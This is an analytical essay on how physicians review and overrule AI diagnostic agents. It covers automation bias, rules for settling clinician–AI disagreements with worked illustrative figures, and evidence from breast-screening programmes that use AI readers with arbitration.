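Warnings about a particular answer may work better than explanations of it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and a red, amber or green light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. Unlike an explanation, the light gave physicians a judgement that didn't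 come from ChatGPT. The group that saw both scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points, but the trial couldn't separate the effect of the lights from that of the accuracy figure.

### Will reviewers lose their skills?

All these trials measured physicians over an hour or two. An operator needs reviewers who can still diagnose patients after years of mostly approving an agent's work. A physician who rarely lists the possible causes herself may get worse at it, and nobody would notice as long as the agent was usually right.

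There is little evidence on whether relying on AI weakens the diagnostic skills of trainees, who have the most to lose. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* traces the warnings mainly to opinion pieces and surveys. The worry is that learners will use the AI just to get answers, accepting its first suggestion before they have learned to form their own. That worry is reasonable, but it is not evidence of a measured loss of skill.

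An operator could fairly easily monitor whether reviewers are losing diagnostic skill by giving each one a few cases a month without the agent's diagnosis and comparing her accuracy from year to year. These cases would also keep her in practice and show which reviewers are better than the agent at which kinds of problem.

### When the AI checks the clinician

At Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Kenya, a clinician makes the diagnosis and an AI reviews it. This is only indirect evidence about human review of an agent, but it comes from thousands of real patients and shows how much a second check can achieve.

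The tool, AI Consult, reads the clinician's notes during the visit and flags possible mistakes, but the clinician can ignore its warnings. OpenAI and Penda reported in 2025 that it had cut diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13% across nearly 40,000 visits, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with 9,691 patients at 16 of the clinics (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They compared 52 clinical officers who had the tool with 51 who didn't. Clinical officers see patients on their own, much as nurse practitioners do. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the plausible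 range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't show a benefit.

The decisions themselves improved. According to epocrates, reviewers who didn't know which group a case came from found more complete notes, more appropriate diagnoses and sounder treatment plans in the AI group. Experts also judged more than 90% of 1,000 high-severity alerts to be safe and appropriate, and nobody linked a serious adverse event to the tool.

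Better diagnoses may not change outcomes when most patients recover anyway. About 98% of patients in both groups had no treatment failure, so even a very good check could have prevented few failures. Human review of an agent in primary care would face the same problem. To find out whether review works, an operator will have to assess the quality of individual decisions or run an enormous trial. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* also notes that the results may not apply in richer countries, where the standard of care is already high.

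Michigan Public (2026) describes a visit in which a clinician and an AI tool complemented each other. Njeri, a clinical officer, heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining a baby. She said she would have missed it on any other day, and she credited the tool. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. The AI couldn't have heard the baby's heart, but Njeri might not have followed up on the sound without the AI.

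### A review that adds something

A physician might review the agent's diagnosis of the woman with the pain in her side, whose record doesn't mention her contraceptive pill. If the screen first shows the diagnosis, the reasoning and an "approve" button, everything the physician reads will support the mistaken diagnosis.

A better screen would first show the physician the raw evidence: the patient's own words, the X-ray and the questions the agent asked or left out. She would write down her own short list of causes before the software showed her the agent's. The CORA results support this step, since the physicians who caught errors were the ones who had already worked out the right answer. The software should also keep the agent's diagnosis out of the patient's summary, or the physician will read it before making her own list.

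She would then look for information the agent didn't have. For this patient, a phone call and one question about medicines would probably help more than any amount of rereading. g-AMIE's reviewers had no easy way to do this, which may be one reason their edits so rarely improved a diagnosis. In other cases, the new information might come from a physical examination, an old hospital letter or a repeat blood test. If no new information is available and the reviewer knows no more about the disease than the agent does, the operator should ask whether the review is worth doing.

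Reviewers need time for all this. The physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial spent ten to twelve minutes on each written case. An operator who allows thirty seconds can't expect a reviewer to form her own view or phone anyone. But time alone isn't enough, because the physicians in Pakistan had more than twelve minutes per case and bad advice still misled many of them.

Nobody has yet tested this whole sequence on an autonomous agent with real patients. It would cost more per case than a quick sign-off, so an operator would have to reserve it for conclusions flagged by a trigger or a worried patient. It would also produce more open disagreements, in which the physician's view shouldn't automatically prevail. Of the 219 cases where only the physician or only CORA was right at first, CORA was right in 171.

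## How should a disagreement between agent and reviewer be settled?

The right way to settle a disagreement depends on how long the patient can wait, whether the next step can be undone, and whether a test would give the answer. An operator should choose its rules in advance, because reviewers differ on how much weight to give an AI's opinion. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study on detecting melanoma, some clinicians compared the AI's second opinion to that of a more expert colleague, while others compared it to that of a peer or someone less expert.

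### Five possible rules

The simplest rule is that the reviewer prevails. This takes no extra time and makes one person responsible, but it discards the agent's correct answer whenever the reviewer is wrong. She may also be less free to overrule the agent than the rule suggests. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If she accepts the flag, the patient may receive unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify her decision, and she may be liable if the AI was right. She therefore has a reason to accept the flag even though she believes it is wrong.

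Another rule is to treat the patient as possibly ill if either the agent or the reviewer thinks so. This misses few cases but causes more false alarms. Mahdavi, White and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, worked out its effect on 854 patients in a trial of software that reads stress echocardiograms, which are ultrasound scans of the heart before and during exertion. The cardiologists diagnosed coronary artery disease in 153 patients (17.9%). Adding the patients whom only the software flagged would have raised this to 189 (22.1%). The analysis doesn't show how many of the extra 36 had the disease.

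An operator can also ask a third person to decide, as many screening programmes do. This takes another clinician's time and delays the answer, and the third person may reach a third diagnosis.

More tests can settle a dispute if they distinguish between the two diagnoses. For the woman with the pain in her side, a second chest X-ray would help little. A CT scan of her lung arteries could settle the dispute, but it would expose her to some radiation and require a trip to hospital.

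Finally, the patient can choose after hearing both opinions. This makes sense when the choice depends on which risks she would rather take. But she usually can't judge which diagnosis is more likely, and asking her to do so could make her feel responsible for a medical error.

### What the rules do to 100,000 people

Suppose a service assesses 100,000 people, of whom 1% have a disease. The agent has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and a human reader has 85% and 93%. They err independently, so the reader is no more likely to miss a case because the agent missed it. (All these figures are invented.)

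| Result | Ill | Healthy | Share who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 765 | 693 | 52% |
| Only the agent positive | 135 | 9,207 | 1.4% |
| Only the reader positive | 85 | 6,237 | 1.3% |
| Both negative | 15 | 82,863 | 0.02% |

The agent and the reader disagree about 15,664 people, or about 16%. Whichever of them gave the positive result, the other's negative result almost cancels it out, so these people's risk of being ill is barely above the 1% it was before either assessment.

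The chance that a patient flagged by only one of them is ill depends heavily on prevalence. In a hospital clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, about 27% of those whom only the agent flagged would be ill, and about 25% of those whom only the reader flagged, so dismissing either group there would be dangerous.

The next table shows the results of applying the rules to the original 100,000 people, assuming that the third reader is as accurate as the first and makes errors independently, and that the decisive test is never wrong.

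| Rule for disagreements | Ill people found, out of 1,000 | Healthy people flagged | Extra work to settle disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reader prevails | 850 | 6,930 | None |
| The agent prevails | 900 | 9,900 | None |
| The more cautious view prevails | 985 | 16,137 | None |
| A third reader decides | 952 | 1,774 | 15,664 readings |
| A decisive test | 985 | 693 | 15,664 tests |

Compared with letting the reader decide, a third reader would find 102 more ill people and cause about 5,200 fewer false alarms, but would have to read almost one case in six. The cautious rule would find another 33 ill people but cause more than 14,000 extra false alarms. Those people would still need follow-up, so the rule's main burden comes later.

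None of the rules helps the 15 ill people (1.5% of everyone with the disease) whom both the agent and the reader missed. The two agreed on these cases, so no arbiter will see them.

Shared errors make this group larger. If the agent misses a share *m*₁ of ill people, the reader misses a share *m*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then:

P(both miss) = *m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

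With miss rates of 10% and 15% and no correlation between the misses, the agent and the reviewer would both miss 1.5% of ill people, or 15 in 1,000. With a correlation of 0.33, they would both miss about 5%, or 50 in 1,000. The disputed cases would then include only 150 of those 1,000 ill people instead of 220, so arbitration could save fewer patients even though the agreement rate would rise slightly.

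An agent and a reviewer can easily share errors when they rely on the same incomplete record, such as the one that left out the woman's contraceptive pill. If they agree, no rule for settling disagreements will ever apply to that patient. (A second AI may share the agent's errors for other reasons too.)

### Calling in a second physician

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a "rule of disagreement". After a physician makes a diagnosis, an AI assesses the same case. If the AI's diagnosis contradicts hers, another physician has to give a second opinion. If the two diagnoses agree, nobody needs to do anything more.

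Kempt and Nagel's argument is mainly about responsibility. When two physicians disagree, they are roughly equal experts who have looked at the same evidence, so each has a reason to become less certain. They can discuss their reasons until one persuades the other or they realise they need more evidence. In their view, an AI can't take part in such a discussion, so the burden of proof is entirely on the physician it contradicts. She can't confirm its diagnosis, but she can't responsibly dismiss it without explaining why it is wrong.

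Kempt and Nagel compare a physician whose AI disagrees with her to one who asks a reliable colleague for a second opinion. The colleague disagrees but dies before they can discuss the case. Kempt and Nagel think she can't simply adopt his diagnosis, because he can no longer take responsibility for it. An AI, unlike a living colleague, can't take responsibility either.

Kempt and Nagel acknowledge that under this rule, an AI consulted only after a physician has made a diagnosis saves less time and does nothing about a shortage of doctors. They would make an exception where no doctor is available, because the need for medical care then outweighs the need to assign responsibility carefully.

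With an autonomous agent, the order is reversed. The agent diagnoses first, so the reviewer is already giving the second opinion. A strict version of the rule would require another physician whenever the reviewer changed the agent's conclusion, which in the example above would be all 15,664 disputed cases.

An agent built on a language model can defend its diagnosis and change it when a physician objects, so the claim that an AI can't respond to reasons also needs updating. But Linzmayer and Elhadad found that models often adopt a wrong answer after reading one sentence that asserts it. So if the agent gives way to the physician, that is only weak evidence that she is right.

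But human second opinions often involve less discussion than the argument assumes. Kempt and Nagel count the routine second reading of mammograms as a second opinion, and two readers who agree may never discuss their reasons.

### Is agreement any safer?

In *Agree to disagree*, Jongsma and Sand (2022) object that the rule treats agreement too lightly. Two assessors can reach the same diagnosis for different reasons, or by coincidence, and both can be wrong. A physician who treats the AI's answer as confirmation needs to justify doing so, just as she would if she overruled it. But if the AI is opaque, she can't tell why it agrees with her.

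Jongsma and Sand reject a rule that requires a second physician whenever the first disagrees with the AI. They conclude that agreement would then require one too, so every case would need two physicians and an AI, which would take longer than having no AI. They instead suggest making AI systems easier to interpret and training physicians to check whether a system is still accurate and receives good data.

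Agreement doesn't prove a diagnosis correct, but that doesn't mean every agreement needs as much scrutiny as a disagreement. In the example, people with two negative results have a 0.02% risk of disease, and a second physician would have to read nearly 83,000 cases to look for 15 ill people. The risk among the disputed cases is about 70 to 80 times higher. If the agent and the reviewer share many errors, however, the gap shrinks and the case for scrutinizing agreements as closely gets stronger. An operator should therefore have someone independently check a sample of the agreed cases.

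### When the dispute isn't about the diagnosis

The same two critics and a third colleague have since argued against any standard procedure for settling disagreements. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a hypothetical 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung and a history of bleeding in the gut. An AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The physician prefers to monitor the patient without treatment, partly because the patient has had bad experiences with these medicines.

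Most of the settlement rules work badly here. The AI and the physician agree about the diagnosis, so another scan wouldn't help. A second physician would cause delay and might suggest a third treatment. Neither view is clearly more cautious, since the AI's recommendation guards against a worsening clot and the physician's against a serious bleed. The physician could also treat the disagreement as a reason to reconsider, and choose a short course of blood thinners as a compromise.

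Pozzi and colleagues argue that an AI and a physician may disagree because they have different evidence, weigh the same evidence differently, or value outcomes differently. A useful first question for a reviewer is which of these applies. But their conclusion that a standard protocol is undesirable goes too far for an operator, because a reviewer with a worried patient on the phone at night needs to know what to do. A protocol can set different defaults for different sources of disagreement and still let the reviewer depart from them if she gives a reason.

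Parsons and Rodman, physicians at the University of Virginia and Harvard, argue that clinicians should keep the treatment decision even when AI is better at diagnosis. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they wrote in an October commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine* that choosing a treatment has no single correct answer. Many patients differ from the people in clinical trials or have different goals, so deviating from the textbook is often good medicine, and someone then has to answer for the decision. Parsons and Rodman also think a clinician who will be held responsible, and who expects to see the patient again, weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences.

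This is a good argument for letting the clinician prevail over the agent on treatment, as long as the patient agrees. It gives no reason to prefer her diagnosis, since whether there is a clot in the lung doesn't depend on who is accountable for the diagnosis. Parsons and Rodman add that a clinician's ownership of a decision is real only if she still thinks it through and has a stake in the result. A remote reviewer who approves a plan in thirty seconds and never hears what happened to the patient hardly meets those conditions.

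### Who turns out to be right?

Whether the evidence favors the agent or the reviewer depends on the AI and the task. If one side were nearly always right, an operator could always defer to it and avoid most of these drawbacks.

Radiologists did much better than the AI in a study of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a genetic condition that makes bones fragile. Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, asked seven radiologists to look for fractures in 336 X-ray images from 48 children. The AI was a commercial product that its makers had not specifically trained on this condition. At least five radiologists disagreed with it in 86 instances, and they were right in 76 (88%). In those 76, the AI had missed a fracture 52 times and reported one that wasn't there 24 times.

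A single reviewer shouldn't expect to be right in 88% of disagreements with the agent, because that figure comes from cases where most of the seven radiologists agreed with each other. Two other paediatric radiologists set the correct answers, so any mistake that radiologists tend to make would also have counted in the seven readers' favour.

Even this AI's output was worth considering. When the same radiologists read the images again with it, their average accuracy per examination rose from 83.4% to 90.7%, although practice may explain part of the gain. When they changed their answer on an image to match the AI, the new answer was right 83% of the time, compared with only 47% when they changed it to contradict the AI. The AI mostly helped them drop fractures that were not there, but they also dropped some real ones, and the share of individual fractures they found fell from 79.9% to 77.1%.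 A sensible version of "the reviewer prevails" would therefore have the reviewer look again before deciding.

An agent did better than clinicians in a study of remote monitoring, where patients with long-term illnesses measure their blood pressure, oxygen level or weight at home. The disagreements were about urgency, not diagnosis. Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026), in *From Days to Minutes*, tested an agent called Sentinel on 500 of these readings. Sentinel looked up each patient's history and chose one of four urgency levels, from "not an issue" to "emergency". Three clinicians from a panel of six rated each reading separately.

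Sentinel chose a higher urgency level than the clinicians' majority in 105 cases and a lower one in 38. Two physicians independently reassessed the 17 cases in which it was higher by at least two levels. One thought the clinicians had underrated the urgency in 15 of them, and the other thought so in 16. For example, an 87-year-old woman had left hospital the day before and gained more than five kilograms in about two days, which suggested that she was retaining fluid. Most of the clinicians had rated her weight "not an issue".

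Those percentages overstate the physicians' support for the agent. They endorsed its full level of urgency, or a higher one, in only 7 and 11 of the 17 cases, and in most of the others chose a level between the agent's and the clinicians'. They also saw the agent's reasoning before they decided, which may have swayed them. Nobody reassessed the 38 cases that the agent rated as less urgent than the clinicians did, which could include the most dangerous errors. All the researchers were affiliated with AnsibleHealth, which developed Sentinel.

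The clinicians also often disagreed with each other. On average, two clinicians chose the same level only 60% of the time, and when they rated a reading again, they repeated their earlier answer about 76% of the time. Each clinician's median time per reading was between 7 and 28 seconds. If the reviewer's decision had always prevailed, the outcome would often have depended on which clinician was on duty.

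The AI was also right in most of the disagreements in the dermatology study in the previous section. An operator can't take a general rule from any of these results. It has to find out who was right in its own disagreements, and count cases where the agent judged the condition more serious separately from those where the reviewer did.

### What cardiologists say they would do

When the choice is theirs, physicians seem to prefer more tests. Mahdavi and colleagues asked 61 consultant cardiologists in Britain what they would do if an AI contradicted their diagnosis of coronary artery disease. The most common answer was to order further tests. Many would ask a colleague or review the patient's records more widely, and a few would do nothing.

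The cardiologists also estimated how confident they would have to be in their own diagnosis to take no further action. The average was 69% when only they had found disease and 65% when only the AI had. Taken literally, the 65% figure means that a cardiologist could ignore the AI's warning while thinking there was a 35% chance that the patient was ill. That is a high risk to accept for a disease that can cause a heart attack. The cardiologists may not have meant their estimates so precisely, and a survey can't show how they behave with real patients.

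More tests quickly become expensive. In the echocardiogram trial, the software and the cardiologist disagreed in 113 (18%) of the 625 cases where both gave a clear answer. Mahdavi and colleagues estimate that a one-percentage-point rise in false positives across Britain's 61,000 scans a year would lead to about 610 unnecessary investigations and cost roughly £1.4 million.

### Matching the rule to the case

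The reviewer should first check whether she and the agent had the same facts. If they didn't, she should correct the record and have the agent reassess the case. This may settle many disputes. For the rest, the following defaults seem reasonable, although nobody has compared them in a trial with an autonomous agent.

| Situation | Default rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting could cause death or serious harm | The more alarmed view prevails until someone has examined or tested the patient | A possible clot in the lung |
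| The patient can wait, and a safe test would settle it | Do the test | Possible anaemia |
| No decisive test, and the next step is hard to undo | A third specialist or a panel decides before anyone takes that step | Surgery for a disputed cancer |
| No decisive test, and the next step is easy to undo | The reviewer looks again and prevails, with a date for a follow-up | Tension headache or mild migraine |
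| Agreement on the diagnosis, but not on which risk to take | The patient chooses with her clinician's advice | Whether to treat a very small clot |

The rule for urgent cases is practical only if the next step is small. On a phone service where 1% of callers are ill, sending everyone with a disputed result to hospital would mean thousands of unnecessary trips. A nurse could phone these callers first and send in only those she still thinks may be ill.

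A third person should assess the case before seeing either opinion, and then see both without knowing which one came from the agent. Otherwise she may side with a colleague out of loyalty, or with the agent because of its reputation. The operator also has to set a deadline for her answer and specify what happens if she misses it. If the condition is dangerous and the deadline passes without an answer, the patient should go to hospital.

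Suppose the woman's physician suspects a clot, but the agent still ranks pleurisy first after adding the pill to her record. The case is urgent and a decisive test exists, so she should go to hospital that evening. She should hear both opinions and the reason for the scan, and she can refuse the scan. If it shows no clot, the agent's diagnosis may have been right, but sending her to hospital still wouldn't have been a mistake.

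## What have screening programmes shown about AI readers and arbitration?

Breast screening programmes used double reading long before AI arrived. Two specialists each look at a woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide whether to recall her for more tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a panel arbitrates. Double reading finds roughly 6% to 15% more cancers than a single reader would, and it keeps recalls low because arbitrators reject many of the extra false alarms.

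The arbitrator's opinion isn't always independent. In the Danish programme described in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, the first two readers can't see each other's decisions, but the arbitrator sees both and may have been the second reader of the same case.

Britain has about 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, so replacing one of the two readers with AI is attractive. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, pooled 13 studies covering 1.03 million screens and found that programmes detected about as many cancers with AI as without it. No other part of medicine has as much evidence on what happens when an AI and a clinician disagree. Programmes also follow women for years, so they can often find out whether the AI or the clinician was right.

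Reading a mammogram is much simpler than what a diagnostic agent does. Every reader looks at the same few images and judges whether they show signs of cancer. An agent also has to decide what evidence to gather, and its worst mistake may be failing to ask a question it should have asked.

### A British study with real panels

Most of the pooled studies simulated arbitration from old records, so the arbitrators had never seen an AI's opinion. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) ran the arbitration again with human panels. They took the records of 50,000 women from two London screening centres and excluded about 9%, mostly because the AI couldn't process their images. One arm used the decisions of the two original readers, while Google's AI replaced the second reader in the other.

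Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then settled 8,732 cases from both arms under each centre's usual rules. They knew which opinions came from the AI, and their decisions did not affect the women's care. The records covered 39 months after each screening, so Warren and colleagues could also count interval cancers, which appear between two screenings, and cancers found at the next screening three years later. In all, 723 women had a cancer found at the original screening, between screenings or at the next screening.

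| | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer flagged before arbitration | 403 | 473 |
| Women with cancer recalled after arbitration | 347 | 356 |
| Share of all women recalled | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| Cases sent to a panel | 3,449 | 5,283 |

The AI arm had identified 70 more cancers than the human arm before arbitration, but only nine more after it. The final differences in cancers detected and women recalled were not statistically significant. Replacing one reader with AI was therefore about as good as keeping two human readers. It didn't lead to earlier detection, even though the AI had flagged many of the cancers diagnosed later.

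The panels correctly overruled the AI on 2,307 of the 3,124 healthy women it had flagged for recall, but they also overruled it on 93 women with cancer. Thirteen of those cancers had been found at the original screening, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were found at the next screening.

Not all 93 should be counted as panel errors. Experts had recorded the cancer's location for 84 of the women, and for 36 of them the AI had marked only the wrong place. A panel that looked there and saw healthy tissue was right about the mark. For another 24, however, the AI had marked only the cancer.

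The AI had flagged roughly 105 of the 371 cancers that were found later, and panels overruled it on 80 of them, or about three-quarters. The panels overruled its false alarms at almost the same rate, so they apparently found it very hard to distinguish these early cancers from healthy tissue.

The AI gave the panels little help. It drew a box around a suspicious area, without a score or an explanation. Unlike the panels, it also couldn't compare a mammogram with earlier ones. About 75% of the 93 women for whom a panel overruled the AI had earlier images on file, compared with about 50% of all the women whose cases went to a panel in the AI arm. A panel that saw no change since the last screening had a sensible reason to disregard the box, even if doing so was sometimes wrong.

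AI also moved some of the work from reading to arbitration. The number of initial human readings fell by 46%, counting those for women whose images the AI couldn't process. At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, cases sent to the arbitration panel rose from 891 to 2,158. At the other centre, which already arbitrated every proposed recall, they rose from 2,558 to 3,125. Warren and colleagues assume that an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, and estimate that total reading time would still fall by 36% to 44%. Applying that assumption directly to their counts gives a reduction of about a third.

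### Stockholm's radiologists and the AI's lone alarms

ScreenTrustCAD tested AI during the routine screening of 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital in 2021 and 2022 (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). Two radiologists and an AI each read every mammogram without seeing the others' decisions. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists, who could now see the AI's score and markings, discussed the case and decided whether to recall the woman. The researchers could then work out what each combination of readers would have found. The AI's maker, Lunit, was one of the study's funders.

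One radiologist plus the AI found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists. With the AI, cases for discussion rose 21%, from 4,104 to 4,972, but recalls fell 4%. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, cite a 38% rise in arbitration, which doesn't match the 21% rise in the trial's own counts.

A follow-up analysis of 54,991 of the women looked at how the discussions went. The table combines figures from Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* and Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*. The last column is the product of the other two.

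| Who flagged the mammogram | Recalled after discussion | Recalled women who had cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | about 10 |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | about 5 |
| One radiologist and AI | 38.6% | 25% | about 97 |
| Two radiologists, not AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | about 14 |

The radiologists recalled women flagged only by a colleague three times as often as women flagged only by the AI, although the AI's flags led to twice as many cancer diagnoses. The mismatch between recall and cancer is wider in the last two rows. When a radiologist and the AI agreed, cancer was about seven times as likely as when two radiologists agreed without the AI, yet recall was less likely.

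The trial's design may explain part of this apparent bias in favour of colleagues. When only the AI flagged a mammogram, two radiologists had already passed it as normal, and the people discussing it knew that. In routine use, only one radiologist would have passed it. The 22% is also high partly because the radiologists recalled only the most convincing of the AI's cases. The figures don't show how many cancers were among the cases they dismissed.

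Dembrower later presented results from routine screening in which AI had fully replaced one of the two radiologists. AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings* (2024) reports a similar pattern, with more mammograms flagged, fewer recalls and a higher cancer detection rate.

### What a simulation can't show

Marinovich, Wylie and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) for breast cancer screening*, found a less favourable result in 108,970 Australian mammograms. Replacing one reader with AI would have cut human readings, including arbitrations, by 41%. The recall rate would have fallen from 3.38% to 3.14%, but cancer detection would also have fallen, from 6.97 to 6.37 per 1,000 screens.

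In this simulation, when the AI and the first radiologist disagreed, the researchers used the original arbitrator's decision, or the second reader's if there had been no arbitration. Neither the arbitrators nor the second readers had seen the AI's output. The AI flagged interval cancers that the radiologists had missed, at a rate of 0.72 per 1,000 screens, but nobody in the simulation could look again at those screens. The London panels could look again and still rejected most of the interval cancers that the AI had flagged, so the simulation may be less pessimistic than it seems.

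Sossavi and colleagues report that arbitration rose by 11% in the Australian study, which is plausible only if they mean percentage points. The AI's specificity was 81% and the radiologists' was 97%, so two radiologists would disagree about at most 6% of healthy women, and the AI and a radiologist about at least 16%. In another simulation, *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, arbitration rose from 3.3% to 12.3% of cases, but total human workload still fell by at least 30%.

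How much an AI reader increases arbitration depends heavily on its threshold, the score above which it flags a mammogram. A programme can reduce arbitrations by raising the threshold, but the AI will then flag fewer early cancers.

### Letting the AI decide how closely people look

An AI can guide radiologists without having a vote itself. In Sweden's MASAI trial, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 or higher, the AI also marked suspicious areas. Sossavi, Roy and Molière note that radiologists were to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless they saw an obvious false alarm.

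The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises earlier results, in which AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for double reading, and reduced reading work by 44%. However, finding more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit, since some might never have caused harm. The rate of interval cancers is a better test, because it should fall if a programme catches dangerous cancers earlier.

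*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the trial's goal of ruling out an increase of 20% or more, but it doesn't prove that AI reduces interval cancers. Sensitivity was clearly higher with AI, at 80.5% compared with 73.8%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

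In Germany's PRAIM study, two radiologists still read every mammogram, with two kinds of AI support. The software tagged mammograms as "normal" if it rated them very unlikely to show cancer. It also had a "safety net" for those it rated very suspicious. The radiologist first read these without seeing that rating. If she judged one normal, an alert showed her where to look again, and she could accept or reject it. If either radiologist then considered the case suspicious, a conference that included both of them and a head radiologist decided whether to recall the woman.

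Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed data from 461,818 women. For 260,739 of them, at least one reader used AI software. After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. Recalls were slightly lower with AI, and the share of cases that went to a conference was about the same. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software, and they used it more often for mammograms that looked normal. The researchers adjusted for this, but a randomised trial would be more convincing. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software.

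The safety net showed 2,233 alerts, and radiologists accepted 1,077 of them (48%). The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of all the cancers found in the AI group. So radiologists do act on AI alerts that contradict their own reading, at least when alerts are rare. Fewer than one mammogram in a hundred had an alert, and it appeared after the radiologist had formed her own opinion.

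The "normal" tags are harder to assess. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged mammograms and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. The tagged ones could have been easier to read, or the tag could have made radiologists less careful. They still found 20 cancers among the 154,891 tagged mammograms in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues calculate that if nobody had read the tagged mammograms, cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. That calculation can't include cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed, which would appear later as interval cancers.

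| Study | What the AI does | People who read every mammogram | Who decides when only the AI is suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | Replaces the second reader | One | A panel of two readers |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Replaces one reader | One (two during the trial) | Two radiologists in discussion |
| Marinovich and colleagues | Replaces one reader, in a simulation | One | The original arbitrator or second reader, from old records |
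| MASAI | Sets the number of readers and marks suspicious areas | One, or two for the highest scores | The radiologists reading the case |
| PRAIM | Tags likely normal mammograms and sends alerts | Two | The radiologist who gets the alert, then a conference |

### Second readers who know what the AI thinks

In PRAIM, the radiologist commits to a reading before she sees the alert. Sossavi and colleagues tested the opposite order in Strasbourg. Four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The radiologists saw the first reader's marks from the start and could keep them, delete them or add new ones. The first reader was an AI for half of the cases and one of five other radiologists for the other half. Independently of this split, the researchers revealed who the first reader was in half of the cases.

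The second readers were more willing to correct the AI than a colleague. When the first read was equally wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that read came from the AI. For example, if second readers corrected 30% of a colleague's errors, twice the odds would mean correcting about 46% of the AI's. Most of the difference came from second readers removing the AI's false alarms.

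This scepticism also led second readers to dismiss 13 correct AI alarms, mostly for small or subtle tumours. They never dismissed a cancer that a human first reader had marked.

Final accuracy was also lower when the AI read first, at 80.8% compared with 85.0% when a human did. The AI found about as many cancers as the human first readers, but its specificity was 71.5%, while theirs averaged 84.5%. Second readers corrected a larger share of the AI's errors, but the AI made many more errors than the human first readers.

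Telling the second readers who had read first raised the share of first-reader errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%. It made little difference to the 13 dismissed cancers, as the second readers knew the first reader was an AI in seven of those cases and didn't know in six. This weakens the case for hiding the agent's identity from an arbitrator, though the second readers were reviewing a single opinion rather than settling a disagreement between two.

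The results may not apply directly to routine screening. More than a third of the women had cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in a real programme, and the readers had no earlier images for comparison.

### Errors that arbitration can't reach

*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (Baek, Oh and colleagues, 2026) shows why arbitration is much better at removing false alarms than at finding missed disease. The study used 6,904 retinal photographs from a hospital in Seoul. Three specialists had already labelled each one without seeing the AI's answer. In the simulated workflow, the AI and one specialist read every photograph, and another specialist's label settled any disagreement. Some of the researchers work for VUNO, which makes the AI.

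This rule amounts to a majority vote among three readers, so when the AI misses a disease, both specialists have to spot it. Both also have to reject a false alarm to overrule the AI, but that is much easier, because specialists rarely report a disease that isn't there.

| Disease | AI false alarms corrected | AI misses corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Age-related macular degeneration (damage to the centre of the retina) | 230–338 of 358 | 2–20 of 67 |
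| Diabetic retinopathy (eye damage from diabetes) | 65–70 of 72 | 17–20 of 37 |
| Retinal vein occlusion (a blocked vein) | 490–492 of 492 | 0–1 of 2 |
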